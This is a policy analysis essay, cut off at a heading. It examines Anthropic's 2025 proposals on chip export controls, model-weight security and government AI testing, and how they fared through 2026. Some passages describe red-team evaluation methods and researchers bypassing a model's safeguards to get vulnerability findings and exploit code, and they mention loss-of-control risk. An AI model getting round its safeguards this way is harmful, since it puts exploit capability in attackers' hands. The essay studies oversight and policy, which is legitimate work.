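A few weeks before Anthropic wrote to the White House, Amodei published an argument for keeping advanced chips out of China, based on powerful AI arriving in 2026 or 2027. In its submission, Anthropic used that argument to propose specific changes to US rules. None of the proposals has a date, so it isn't obvious how much they depend on timing.

### What Anthropic asked for

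The first request concerned the H20, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2024 for sale to China and that US rules didn't yet cover. Anthropic conceded that the H20 does worse than Nvidia's H100 in the initial stage of training, but it is very good at generating text. That ability now matters for training too, because a model writes enormous numbers of attempted answers during reinforcement learning. Nvidia had designed chips around the rules before. As Allen explained in written testimony to the House science committee, when the first controls, in October 2022, limited processing power and how fast chips exchange data, the company made a weaker version of the H100, the H800, for the Chinese market. The government banned the H800 a year later.

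Anthropic hoped its next two requests would stop chip smuggling through third countries. A country with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the US government before it could host a data center with more than 50,000 American chips. The country would promise to align its export controls with American ones, take security measures against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

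The other change Anthropic wanted was a lower review threshold in the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office in January 2025. Buyers in a large middle group of countries, neither close allies nor under an arms embargo, could order just under 1,700 H100s, about $40 million worth, without a review, and these orders didn't count toward the rule's caps. Anthropic left the new number to the four members of the government's End-User Review Committee. At 1,700 chips per order, a smuggler would need about 30 orders to collect 50,000 chips and nearly 600 to collect a million.

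Anthropic also asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, and for "appropriate" restrictions on "certain" model weights, which it didn't specify. The Diffusion Rule had already created new controls on closed weights, which companies keep secret, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Anthropic mentioned chipmaking tools only in its general case for controls and made no specific request about them, an omission that matters if powerful AI comes late.

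### One stolen model

Anthropic placed laboratory security directly after chips because it thought the theft of "even a single frontier model" could badly damage the whole system of controls.

Anthropic also wanted US spy agencies to make foreign AI development a top priority for collection and analysis, which would give early warning of a rival's progress and support the export controls. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for confidential computing, which keeps model weights encrypted even while the model is running. It suggested that federal purchasing rules reward companies with better security. It also asked for a study of what protection highly autonomous models might need, partly to keep people in control of them.

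Stealing one model would probably do less damage than Anthropic implied, at least in 2025. The thief would still need chips to run many copies and to train the next model. A stolen model also loses value quickly. A copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet stolen in March 2025 would be of little use now. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by three quarters each year, as Amodei guesses, a model that took 100,000 chips to train could be matched two years later with about 6,000.

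The exception is a model good enough to do AI research, because it could help the thief build its successor. So security matters most from shortly before powerful AI arrives onward, and the forecast date mainly sets the deadline for having it in place. If powerful AI were coming in 2045, AI companies would still have secrets worth protecting, but they could improve their defenses gradually.

In November 2026, twenty months after the submission, Anthropic postponed training its next model, partly because it wanted better protection for its weights. In June of that year, Amodei had gone further than the 2025 incentives by proposing a law that would require developers of advanced AI to meet strong security standards and hire people to try to break in.

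### The January 2025 argument

Amodei's argument in the DeepSeek essay has five steps, and the date affects nearly all of them.

| Step | Claim | Where the date enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Powerful AI will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars | Indirectly, because better methods reduce the number of chips each year |
| 2 | It will most likely arrive in 2026–2027 | This is the forecast |
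| 3 | China can't make enough good chips by then | Directly |
| 4 | Only well-enforced controls can keep China from getting millions of chips from abroad | Partly, because smugglers with more time can collect more |
| 5 | Controls are therefore the main thing that decides whether China has powerful AI too | Through steps 2 to 4 |

If China gets the chips, Amodei expects a "bipolar" world in which both countries have powerful AI. He thinks the balance might not last, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and has a larger industrial base. If China doesn't get the chips, he expects a "unipolar" world in which only the United States and its allies have powerful AI, at least for a time. He thinks they might then make their lead last, since AI can help build better AI. He adds in a note that he wants to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny anyone AI's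 benefits in science and medicine.

For the third step, Amodei relied on an earlier article he wrote with Matt Pottinger. They had argued that Huawei's Ascend chips, the best in China, were much less capable than Nvidia's leading chip, and that China seemed unable to make enough of them even for itself. It was safe to assume this would still be true in 2027, but assuming the same for 2037 would be little more than a guess. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, took more than four years to go from announcing its Arizona factory to producing chips there, even though it could buy the best tools in the world.

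The fourth step has held up least well. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. By his figures, 50,000 chips cost about $1 billion, so a million would cost about $20 billion. To collect a million chips in two years, smugglers would have to move $10 billion worth a year. Over ten years, they would have to move only $2 billion worth a year, although the oldest chips would be nearly useless by the end.

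They seem to have managed the faster rate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some of this gap has legitimate causes, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the servers that pass through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach. Nanos and his colleagues estimate the trade visible in these figures at $11 billion or more for 2026. SemiAnalysis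 sells such estimates, and outsiders can't check its private sources. But even half that amount would be far more than Amodei allowed for.

This means that the controls of 2025 weren't the "well-enforced" ones Amodei had in mind. It also means that his division between a unipolar and a bipolar world was too simple, since China may end up with enough chips to be a year behind. It doesn't refute the argument for controls, because without them China could have bought many more chips openly.

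### Two footnotes

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called blocking the sale of chips and chipmaking tools perhaps the most important thing the United States could do. One reason he gave was that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in large numbers, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years.

He then wrote in note 35 that he would refuse to sell chips to China even if the timeline were "substantially longer". He argued that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does and will need many years, so selling chips only helps China in the meantime. In note 46, he wrote that controls can slow the autocracies by no more than a few years because "on longer timescales, they will build their own chips."

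The date seems irrelevant according to the first note but decisive according to the second. An example shows how far both can be true. Suppose that under strict controls China can make all the AI chips it needs from 2032. The year is invented, and the essay doesn't specifically support it.

| Powerful AI arrives in | China's chip industry at that point | Effect of the controls at arrival |
|---|---|---|
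| 2027 | Five years from self-sufficiency | A severe shortage of chips in China that could last for years |
| 2031 | One year from self-sufficiency | A shortage, but one that is nearly over |
| 2036 | Self-sufficient for four years | No shortage |

Note 46 describes the difference between the rows, and note 35 implies that refusal is right in all of them. These claims are compatible, because a policy can be right even when it achieves little. But if powerful AI arrives in 2036, Amodei's main argument no longer applies, because there would be neither a unipolar world nor a period in which the democracies could build AI more carefully. The remaining benefit would be that China had less computing power for surveillance and weapons between 2026 and 2032. That may be worth having, but it is much smaller than the benefit he described in 2025.

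Export controls also cost more the longer they last. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter of 2026, or nearly $10 billion a year at that rate. Refusing such sales for one year is fairly cheap, but refusing them until 2032 would cost nearly $60 billion in lost sales.

A rival strategy is for the United States to keep selling chips to China, hope that this slows China's own industry, and stop shortly before powerful AI arrives. This makes sense only if powerful AI arrives late, because under strict controls China would be short of chips in 2027 and 2031 anyway. For the strategy to work in the 2036 case, the sales would have to delay Chinese self-sufficiency by more than four years, and American officials would have to know roughly when powerful AI was coming. The chips China had already bought would also keep working after sales stopped.

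So note 35 depends less on the date than on the claim that sales wouldn't slow China's chipmakers much. The notes are also inconsistent about how long controls could hold China back. If China needs "many years" to build its own industry, controls should be able to hold it back for many years, not just a few.

### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Phenomenal World (2025) gives at least even odds that the Biden-era chip controls stimulated Chinese innovation instead of holding it back. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says controls may also lead chip companies to rearrange their supply chains so that future controls no longer affect them. He says that if AI takes a decade or more to have its effect, these drawbacks matter more and the benefits of controls are weaker.

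Anthropic replies in its May 2026 paper on China that Beijing launched its main programs for chip independence years before the controls. The paper also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that the Chinese leadership wants other countries to depend on China and will not tolerate depending on them (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

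These replies show that China wanted its own chips before 2022, but not that it would have got them as soon without the controls. A Chinese AI company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and demanding customers. Anthropic doesn't really answer this point.

China can't easily buy the machines it lacks for making the most advanced chips. These chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing extremely fine circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the equipment, which China can't legally import. According to Anthropic's paper, China also can't yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Chhabra called chipmaking tools the most durable leverage the United States has, since a buyer can stockpile or smuggle finished chips much more easily than a full set of tools.

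Chip controls matter most if powerful AI is near, because China could use imported chips right away, while controls on chipmaking tools matter more if it is far off, because they help determine whether China becomes self-sufficient in 2030 or 2040. A government that doubted Anthropic's forecast would therefore have had good reason to start with tools. Anthropic made no specific request about tools in March 2025, but it had done so by December, when Chhabra asked for countrywide restrictions on them and for allied governments to match American rules.

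### The May 2026 paper and the 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Trump was visiting China at the time and that Congress was debating chip exports. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies release in 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

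Anthropic based its confidence partly on an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grew. For example, if Nvidia's output tripled and Huawei's rose by half, the percentage would drop from 4 to 2. A small percentage also doesn't settle whether China can make the millions of chips in Amodei's first step, since 4 percent of Nvidia's very large output may still be a lot.

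Anthropic's other figures don't agree very well with the 4 percent figure. Five months earlier, Chhabra had said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies produced probably a hundred times as many of them. Together, these imply a 400-fold gap in computing power, whereas the 4 percent figure implies a 25-fold gap. The comparisons cover different companies and years, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference. Both gaps are enormous, but they would lead to very different estimates of when China will be self-sufficient.

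Anthropic estimated that Chinese models were only "several months" behind, even though Chinese companies have few chips of their own. It blames two workarounds. The first is access to American chips, either smuggled into China or rented abroad. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which was legal because the rules covered the sale of chips and not their remote use.

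The second workaround is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. This resembles stealing a model's weights but doesn't require breaking into the laboratory, so the security measures Anthropic requested in 2025 would do little to prevent it. ChinAI retorts that Anthropic had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it pirated half a million books.

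### Do efficiency gains defeat the controls?

DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for about $6 million, and many people concluded from the company's success in January 2025 that clever engineering could replace chips. Amodei answered that this was the cost of one training run, and that DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 advanced chips worth about $1 billion. Allen likewise said the figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments and the later stages of training. Amodei estimated that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly what one would expect after a year of normal progress.

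Because companies put their savings into better models, the side with more chips should stay ahead, which is a good reason to think China wouldn't overtake the United States. But powerful AI is a fixed level of ability, and China would eventually reach it with fewer chips if the number required kept falling. On this reasoning, controls would delay China, and one can estimate for how long.

Anthropic's May paper cites a study which found that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If the amount needed for a given ability falls to a quarter each year, China would catch up with today's American models after

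log 11 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

That is about 21 months, within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24. The same arithmetic gives a fourfold gap for a 12-month lead and a sixteenfold one for a 24-month lead. The result is rough because it assumes Chinese companies benefit from every improvement as soon as American ones do, but some of the improvement comes from better chips, which the controls would deny them. If the amount they needed only halved each year, the delay would be about three and a half years.

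By this calculation, China would be about 21 months behind whether powerful AI arrived in 2027, 2031 or 2036, provided that the elevenfold gap still existed. The arrival date still matters because the gap may not last.

The calculation also raises a difficulty for Anthropic, because a six-month lead, one reading of "several months", corresponds to only twice as much computing power. Either Chinese companies were getting far more out of smuggling, rented chips and distillation than their domestic supply suggests, or computing power matters less than Anthropic thinks. The SemiAnalysis figures support the first explanation, though Anthropic's remark that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers is compatible with the second.

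### What a lead would be worth

Even a two-year lead in models might not be worth much if people take decades to put AI to use. Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies with very broad uses, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. He thinks the United States is better at putting new technology to use than China, where businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that if AI spreads everywhere before it gives any country a decisive advantage, the outcome depends on how well each country adopts it, and keeping chips away from eager buyers takes more and more effort.

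Anthropic expects armies to use new AI abilities within weeks, and Amodei has compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. The comparison holds only if the leading country's military has already adopted the technology. Ding's history is a useful warning that it may not have, but powerful AI, unlike the earlier technologies, might do much of the work of its own adoption. A commenter on Ding's essay complained that he hardly considers the possibility of very fast progress, which seems fair given how much progress sped up during 2026.

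Another objection is that combining a near-term forecast with chip controls makes everyone hurry. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States will gain a permanent advantage in 2027, they have a strong reason to rush, smuggle chips and steal technology. American companies can justify almost any shortcut by pointing to China. Ding also notes that tighter controls make it harder for the two governments to cooperate on safety.

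Anthropic answers that a close race is more dangerous, because companies only months ahead are afraid to stop and test their models, and governments are afraid to regulate them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the democracies' lead as a "buffer" they can "spend" on developing AI more carefully. He would rely on industry standards and regulation to manage the race among companies within the democracies.

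The size of the buffer is a problem. In September 2026 Amodei asked for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels, which is the entire lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028. Using all of it would leave the close race that Anthropic fears. A lead also doesn't slow anyone down by itself, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another whether or not China is close behind. The reply works only if there are also domestic rules, and in January 2026 Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected them.

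### What the government did

According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. The halt granted Anthropic's first request within weeks, though probably not because of Anthropic. In May 2025, the administration announced that it would not enforce new requirements in the Diffusion Rule. Two months earlier, Anthropic had asked for a lower threshold in that rule and had suggested basing its proposed agreements with foreign governments on it, so the announcement removed the basis for both requests.

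According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a license since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to another country. BIS reminded them of this requirement in May 2026.

The next dispute was about the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. On 2 December 2025, Chhabra urged senators to keep chips of this class out of China. He said that if AI stayed on its current trajectory, people would later see relaxed controls as a mistake comparable to letting China into the World Trade Organization. He also repeated, word for word, the submission's claim that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". Trump announced the same month that he would allow H200 sales to China.

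In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally ended the presumption that officials would refuse applications to export H200 chips to China, and had them judge each application individually. The Federal Register text requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the chips, that making more for China won't use factory capacity needed for American customers, and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips. The government collected a 25 percent tariff by routing the chips through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

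At Davos that month, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). Three people told The Information that the official in charge of BIS later pressed his staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

The conditions in the January rule would make sense if powerful AI were decades away. They protect American customers' supply but don't address who will have the most computing power in 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for years that the United States shouldn't give up the Chinese market, which is also a long-run argument. Officials who believed Anthropic's forecast would have found the sales much harder to justify.

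Congress was more sympathetic to Anthropic but slower. In June 2026 Amodei endorsed two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH. MATCH would push allied countries to adopt American limits on chipmaking tools, and OVERWATCH would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China much as it reviews arms sales. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed MATCH and the remote-access bill as pending.

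### The position in December 2026

In November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-family chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She didn't explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The licensing policy hadn't changed, so the sales could start again.

A day earlier, on 16 November, the Commerce Department had announced a 132-page rule on chips in foreign data centers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires new licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Sellers and data centers must also investigate whether anyone in China or another embargoed country owns or controls their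 customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) adds that the rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a license to rent large numbers of them abroad.

| Request in March 2025 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control the H20 | Granted in April 2025 and reversed three months later; the stronger H200 became eligible for licenses in January 2026 |
| Agreements with countries that host over 50,000 chips | No general requirement; new licenses for five high-risk countries instead |
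| A threshold below 1,700 H100s | Overtaken when the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's new requirements |
| More money for enforcement | Anthropic was still asking for larger budgets in May 2026 |
| Limits on some model weights | No lasting system, though the government temporarily restricted an Anthropic model in June 2026 |

The November rule gives Anthropic much of what it wanted on smuggling and nearly all of what it wanted on remote access. Nvidia reportedly responded quickly by telling manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for data centers there. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled. But Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home on the chips they already have and using foreign data centers only to run those models.

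Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off access. If powerful AI arrived by the end of March, as Anthropic's announcement predicted, the rule would have been fully in force for six weeks, far too short a time to change who develops it first. If it arrived in 2029 or 2030, the rule would have had two or three years to widen the gap in computing power, and China would probably still be unable to make enough chips of its own. The controls that Anthropic justified with an early date may therefore do the most good if powerful AI arrives a few years later than it predicted.

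## Government capacity to test AI models

Anthropic put government testing of AI models first among its six requests, ahead of the chip controls. It argued for this request mostly by citing tests of models that already existed, and hardly used its forecast.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and build on the testing agreements the institute had signed with AI companies, including Anthropic. President Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order in January, so Anthropic had reason to fear for the institute, which was created under Biden. Anthropic also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AISI's parent agency, to write national-security evaluations with the intelligence agencies, the Defense and Homeland Security departments and AI developers. The government would need classified computing systems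 and a team of people who understood both AI and national security to run these evaluations.

Such an evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm with an AI system. Testers might imagine a small criminal gang that wants to shut down a hospital's computers. They then divide the attack into stages, work out where most attackers fail, and write harmless tasks that require the same skills.

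They then give the tasks to the model, ideally a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. The score means little until they compare it with what people can do without the model. If one amateur in twenty completes a task with a search engine and eight in twenty complete it with the model, the model has removed an obstacle. If one in twenty succeeds either way, the model hasn't removed an obstacle, even if its answers sound expert.

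Testers also try to get around the safeguards, then judge how much risk remains. A dangerous ability may be tolerable if the model runs on a company's own servers behind strong safeguards, but it is much less tolerable if anyone can download the model's weights, because users can then remove the safeguards.

Government testers have an advantage over company testers because intelligence agencies know which groups want such weapons and what has stopped them so far. The agencies can't put that knowledge into a test on an ordinary commercial server, so Anthropic asked for classified computing.

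### The evidence in the submission

Anthropic cited two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. The company found this in its own tests and said that voluntary exercises with AISI and its British counterpart had confirmed it. Anthropic didn't think R1 was capable enough to threaten national security, but was worried because the model answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious purpose was obvious.

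Anthropic was worried about a future model, rather than either of these two, that would be as capable as Claude's successors, as compliant as R1, and free for anyone to download. The submission gives no scores for either model, so "concerning improvements" could mean a rise from negligible help to slight help. Still, officials could check this evidence, unlike a forecast of powerful AI.

This part of the submission also uses a different timeframe. Anthropic expected dramatic advances, especially in biology and cybersecurity, within two to four years, a period ending between March 2027 and March 2029. The later date is two years after the end of the period in the announcement, and the argument does not depend on powerful AI existing by then.

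Anthropic suggested waiting for evidence of critical risks before making tests mandatory. This sensibly avoids basing a law on guesses, but until the government has its own testers, AI companies produce most of the evidence, and a company that dislikes rules can search for risks less thoroughly. Anthropic also didn't say how much risk would count as critical.

### How much depends on the date

The case for government testers would be almost as strong if powerful AI weren't coming until 2045. An attacker needs help in only one field, so a model can be dangerous without matching Nobel laureates in most fields. The need for testers depends on when the first dangerous model arrives, which can be years before powerful AI.

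The need for government testing arose early in the period for which Anthropic had forecast powerful AI, if not before it. In May 2025, less than three months after its submission to the government, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, though it called this a precaution. Thirteen months after the submission, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release. An official who had put off hiring testers because they thought the forecast was nonsense would have been unprepared for Mythos Preview.

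Anthropic's forecast makes its request for government testing capacity more urgent, because agencies need time to recruit experts who could earn far more at an AI company, get them security clearances and build classified data centers. Even a partly staffed testing team is useful, because the first few people can start work as soon as they are hired.

### From AISI to CAISSI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk. But FedScoop judged that the center's main role was more or less the same, and the AI Action Plan affirmed its testing work in July.

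Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Anthropic's computing commitments for twelve months total $70 billion, or about $8 million an hour, so the center's annual budget would pay for about 75 minutes of that computing.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

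Spending even $100 million on testing is easy to justify as insurance, almost regardless of when powerful AI arrives. If there were a 5 percent chance of needing the testing, it would have to prevent a loss of only $2 billion to break even, and a single large cyberattack can cost more than that.

Meanwhile, CAISI was losing influence. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that a presidential order in early June divided model testing among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

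On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the Department of Commerce says better captures the technology's promise. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as the AI industry's main government contact for testing. In November, however, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called it a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

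Some work has continued. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of test tasks from Scale AI that should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. But a team without a leader, a publication record or a clear distance from the White House will find it hard to report unwelcome results, which are the most valuable kind.

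### Mythos Preview and the June 2026 proposal

Amodei said in June that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois were meant to show lawmakers where the real dangers were. He thought Mythos Preview had now shown that cybersecurity was one of them. He thought biological risks might follow soon, and risks from AI systems acting on their own not long after. He also worried that the early policy responses were at least a year behind the technology.

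Mythos Preview arguably met the condition in the March 2025 submission, though not in the way Anthropic had described. The government was supposed to produce the evidence and deliberate about it. Instead, Anthropic discovered the danger in its own product, declared it undeniable and proposed the rule.

Amodei modeled that rule on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

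Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a law that would require a large developer to test its own models, publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's enactment, the developer would also have to bring in an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models, question its staff and publish a review. Because companies might look for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

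The framework is more tentative than Amodei's essay about blocking models. It lists options and suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter version. The agency might be able to fine a developer, forbid further releases until the company corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The comparison with aircraft is rather loose. An airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator has certified it, whereas Anthropic's proposed evaluator would review periodic reports and wouldn't have to approve each model before release.

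In 2025 Anthropic wanted the government to build the capacity to test AI models, but in 2026 it proposed relying mainly on private evaluators, whom a government agency might later supplement or replace. That may be realistic for a center with $10 million a year, but the government would still need its own experts to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

### The executive order

Trump had already signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

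The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license for new models.

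This process gave Anthropic much of what it had wanted in March 2025, including classified tests and a role for the intelligence agencies. But it covered only cyber capabilities, while the evidence in Anthropic's submission had been about biological weapons. Officials evidently found Mythos Preview more persuasive than Anthropic's earlier warnings, and they prepared for the cyber danger they had just seen.

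### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a few trusted partners could use. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June, a day after Amodei called for a government power to block unsafe models, the Commerce Department used such a power to order Anthropic to cut off access to two models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

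Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. It said the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It also said the flaws shown in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. Anthropic thought applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

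The later tests mostly support Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. Testers would normally make this comparison before deciding that a model is dangerous. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the product back on sale, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), the order confused much of the AI and cybersecurity community, who asked what made these two models uniquely risky.

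There was also a reasonable case for the order. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, so an easy way around them would be a matter of national security. Officials who had just learned of the bypass may not have known how narrow it was, and a short suspension while they found out would have been a precaution that did little harm. The order's focus on foreigners is harder to explain, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

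The suspension lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Four days later Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a license to export either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

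Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for testing. This help would ease the shortage of public money but make the evaluators depend on a company they are supposed to test.

More testers might not have prevented the dispute. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, and officials still ordered Fable offline three days afterward. They lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low for added ability, since older models could do the same things.

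### The unpublished framework

Anthropic and OpenAI disliked these case-by-case decisions and asked for a written review process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The White House said on 3 August that it had finished one on time, but it wouldn't disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the draft with major AI companies the next day, and Forlini (2026) found that the officials had no plans to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still secret on 10 September.

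Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The table compares the framework and the June order with Anthropic's proposal.

| | Anthropic's proposal | The order and reported framework |
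|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Required of the largest developers | Voluntary |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research | Cyberattacks in the order; undefined "national security risks" in the framework |
| Testers | The developer and an independent evaluator | Officials from several agencies |
| Timing | Reports every six months, plus a summary of tests at major releases | Up to 30 days before release |
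| Publication | Results and reviews, with some redactions | None so far |
| Power to block | Several options, with limits | None in the order |

Open-weight models seem to be exempt, although DeepSeek R1 was one of the two examples Anthropic gave in 2025. The exemption may matter less than it appears, because a Chinese company is very unlikely to volunteer its model to the NSA, and American officials can download and test the weights without permission once they are public. But by then, officials can't stop anyone else from using the model.

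### Arbitrary power

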